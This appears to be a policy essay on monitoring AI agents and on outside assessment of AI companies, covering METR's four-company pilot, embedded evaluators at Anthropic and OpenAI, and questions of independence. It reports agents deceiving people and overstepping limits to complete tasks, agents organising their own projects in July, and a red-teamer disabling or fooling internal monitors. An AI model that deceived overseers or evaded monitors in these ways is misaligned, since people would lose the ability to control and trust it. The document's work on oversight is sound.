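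OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring customers' use of Astra takes "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. The amount of compute depends heavily on when the monitor runs. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps and rereads an average of 100,000 tokens of history each time, for a total of 50 million. If each step adds 2,000 new tokens, a monitor that reads the finished record once processes 1 million tokens, or 2% of the agent's total. A monitor that rereads the history before approving each step processes as many tokens as the agent does. If each approval takes five seconds, it also delays the agent by more than 40 minutes in total. Companies can reduce both the compute and the delay by checking only risky actions in advance.

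Protecting users' privacy makes long jobs harder to monitor. OpenAI has agreed not to retain some business customers' data. The monitor still works for these customers, but OpenAI can't always explain afterwards why a conversation was stopped. Some software also sends each request separately, without linking it to the previous one. The monitor can flag one of these requests but can't assemble the whole job or pause it automatically. A company could keep only the number of alarms and their outcomes. This would protect users better than keeping full logs, but an auditor couldn't check whether the monitor had classified any particular run correctly.

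Outside testers may also get less information than developers do. AISI intends to use summaries of models' reasoning to monitor its hacking tests. When it tested Astra through the ordinary user connection, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated hacking runs.

No one can centrally monitor a model whose weights anyone can download. A cloud company that hosts the model can monitor its own customers, and an employer can monitor its own agents, but a criminal can run the model privately without a monitor. OpenAI expects openly available models to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. The developer of such a model can't count on catching misuse after release, so it has to rely on testing beforehand and on whatever safeguards survive in the weights. The target then has to detect an attack itself, as Hugging Face had to.

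## Outside assessment of AI companies

Most of the evidence about monitors comes from the companies that run them. OpenAI measures how much misconduct its own monitor catches, and customers and regulators have to trust the result. An outside assessor could check that result, but would need access to the company's records, staff and unreleased models as well as its products.

### From models to companies

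Outside assessors began by testing models. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups examine early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, these groups looked at long tasks, deception, hacking and laboratory planning. METR still does this work, and evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, thinks testing a finished model comes too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to the risks of internal deployment, models recognising when they are being tested, and the company's own conduct, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo concludes that no such test could have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in.

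METR (2025) proposed entity-based assessment instead. It planned regular reviews of each developer, which would together show whether the industry posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems.

### METR's pilot

METR carried out a trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and published the results in May as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared confidential information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which confidential details could be published, and then wrote the public report.

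METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It also asked how well such a group could survive attempts to find it and shut it down. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR assessed the agents' means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

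In assessing motive, METR found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. Some of the evidence came from incidents that companies had privately reported to METR. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitors caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing "an evil Claude", in the words of 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, and trying to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. The models of the time had to write out their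 reasoning to do anything difficult, so METR expected them to find it very hard to evade the monitors.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

The events of July fit both parts of this conclusion fairly well. OpenAI had started the test runs, so they weren't strictly a rogue deployment. But the agents organised their own projects, and they kept going largely because staff didn't treat the warning signs as urgent. A company's ability to stop its agents offers little reassurance if staff don't act on such signs.

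METR's reassurance about written reasoning is less convincing now, because GPT-6 Astra can do much more mathematics without such reasoning than its predecessor could. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its list of updates showed no second industry-wide report by 23 November, but this is weak evidence of a delay because the list also omits the first report. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, agents in early December can do tasks about five times as long as the agents METR assessed in March could.

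### The companies' hold over the pilot

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this a real improvement on some earlier agreements. But METR let them withdraw without public notice until they had approved the release of any confidential information. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to withdraw, and readers would not have known it had taken part.

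Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR told readers about this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting details were removed without a note.

METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies and that this influenced its decisions. It contested relatively few redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its findings, but a regulator would probably want to know which of the four companies had the worst monitors.

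### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues after the break-in was narrower. The agreement covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the Hugging Face attack, but excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were. During the investigators' six days on site, OpenAI let them talk to staff and read transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning.

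Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, so the investigators didn't study the earlier message boards or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims wasn't part of their job. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of why its staff let the tests continue. The staff's reasons matter at least as much as the agents' actions for judging whether OpenAI would respond better next time.

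Outsiders have since examined part of what the agreement left out. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

### Assessors with desks

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto what the team publishes, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).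 Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject:

- METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including any that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed.
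- Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models' neural networks during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about the access, explaining in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can ask for more during the pilot but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes limits on access and a right to explain publicly how they affected the work.

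| Arrangement | Access | What the assessor can publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies | Best internal models, raw reasoning and confidential information | An industry report, without the companies' approval | Any confidential information about itself, or all of it by leaving early |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six staff | Risk assessments that Anthropic can't veto | Certain sensitive information |
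| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, including what it couldn't assess | Confidential evidence, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Results for released models only | Non-public information, and all results for internal models |

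The restriction on Transluce matters most for this question, because its staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish the results. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see them. The public will learn nothing from this assessment about unreleased models, which caused most of the trouble in July.

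Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from having office gossip published. But a decision such as the one in June to let a test continue may leave little evidence beyond people's memories, and Apollo might then be able to report only that OpenAI declined to confirm what employees had said.

In August, METR began studying how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and spoke to the researchers behind them. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic made heavy redactions, arguing that the evidence could help competitors speed up. METR was allowed to list what kinds of evidence were missing and which conclusions depended on them, but readers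 still have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

### Something to judge against

AI assessors have no published rules for how safe a company's agents must be, comparable to the rules financial auditors use to check a company's accounts. Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to describe its working conditions as an assessor, but the standard doesn't cover the safety of the company being assessed.

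Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors use the developer's own safety claims as the standard and try to verify or disprove them. One of the four claims Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove this claim, but confirming it is harder because a search that finds no attempts may have missed some.

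Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for testing them. Cotra would rather have assessors investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as they can. Companies could then copy each other's best practices, outside scientists could contribute, and everyone could judge whether the assessors were competent.

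Cotra is probably right about broad claims, such as that a model's training gave it no incentive to subvert its developers, but assessors can already check narrower ones. An assessor doesn't need a theory of how AI systems come to misbehave to establish whether a monitor covers every internal agent, or whether staff pause a run within 30 minutes of a severe alert.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly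 crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders would have had little basis for that disagreement without access to the private version.

### Independence

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also traces money from investors in Anthropic, through a charitable funder and then a RAND programme, to a $10 million grant to METR. Gyges suspects that the funder always intended the money for METR but admits having no proof.

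METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce likewise takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI will pay for Transluce's computing. Gyges points out that tokens are worth a lot of money. The larger problem may be that a company that supplies the tokens can decide how hard the assessor tests its models. Hacking scores keep rising with the token budget, so an assessor with a small budget could honestly report a reassuring result. An agreement could prevent this by guaranteeing the assessor a budget at least as large as the one the company gives its own agents.

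Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a company's engineers is different from independently assessing the company.

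Financial auditors have faced similar conflicts of interest. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million from other work for the company. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. In 2002, Congress created a board to oversee auditors and barred them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

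Assessors can be independent without refusing payment from the companies they assess. American national banks pay fees that fund their federal examiners, but they can't dismiss an examiner whose findings they dislike. By contrast, each Transluce employee who works on site at OpenAI needs the company's approval. OpenAI may reject people only over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but OpenAI decides whether they apply.

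METR's record is also some evidence that it is frank. It published its disagreement with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold three weeks after its staff had started working inside the company. That doesn't prove METR would be equally frank about something that could end the relationship.

### What happens after a bad finding

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR itself wrote in an older post that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

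Assessors have some influence. METR (2026) updated its review of Anthropic's February risk report to cover changes that Anthropic was expected to make. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to executives and then to the board's safety committee. But an assessor who found that a monitor missed half of all misconduct would have to rely on the company's embarrassment or goodwill to get the monitor fixed.

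Legal powers help only if someone uses them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its examiners had been too slow to make the bank fix the problems they identified. OpenAI's staff made much the same mistake in June. An agreement could reduce the risk by setting the consequences in advance. For instance, it could require a company to stop using a model internally until it has repaired a serious fault, and let the assessor decide when the repair is good enough.

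Illinois will require audits from 2028, which will at least prevent companies from going without an auditor. The requirement won't necessarily settle what a company must do if it fails an audit.

### Cost, secrecy and expertise

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. In late 2025, METR was seeking around $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, including risk assessment. Divided among four companies, that is $1.25 million each, or 0.25% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. Companies would also have to contribute staff time, and permanent teams would be more expensive. This would be a heavy burden for a small start-up, but not for the companies that train the most capable models. METR had also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Donations on that scale can fund assessors, but they make oversight of the industry depend on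 donors' priorities.

Keeping sensitive information secret is a harder problem. Some evidence about how fast AI is improving would help rivals, so a company that published everything might speed up the race it wants to slow. Every assessor is also another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

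Companies could still share more than they do. They could give the full evidence to a second assessor or a government body, which could check the first assessor's reasoning privately. Evidence about safeguards is also less useful to competitors than evidence about training methods, so companies often have less reason to keep it secret. Even Cotra accepts some limits on disclosure. The report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but didn't include the investigators' prompts or code.

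The shortage of assessors may last longest. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35. Six of them are at Anthropic, about a sixth of the organisation, and the same arrangement at all four companies in the pilot would take about two-thirds. New assessors need to understand how models work and how tests of them go wrong. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports.

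Repeatable tests would also let the few available experts assess more systems. METR has released its software for running large evaluations, and at least one government unit now uses it. Ordinary auditors could learn to check logs, permissions and response times, which would free the specialists to study the models. Permanent access would save time too, because assessors wouldn't have to spend the first week of every review learning a company's systems. But familiarity with a company can also make assessors lenient, as it does with bank examiners, so companies and assessors would need to rotate the people who do the work.
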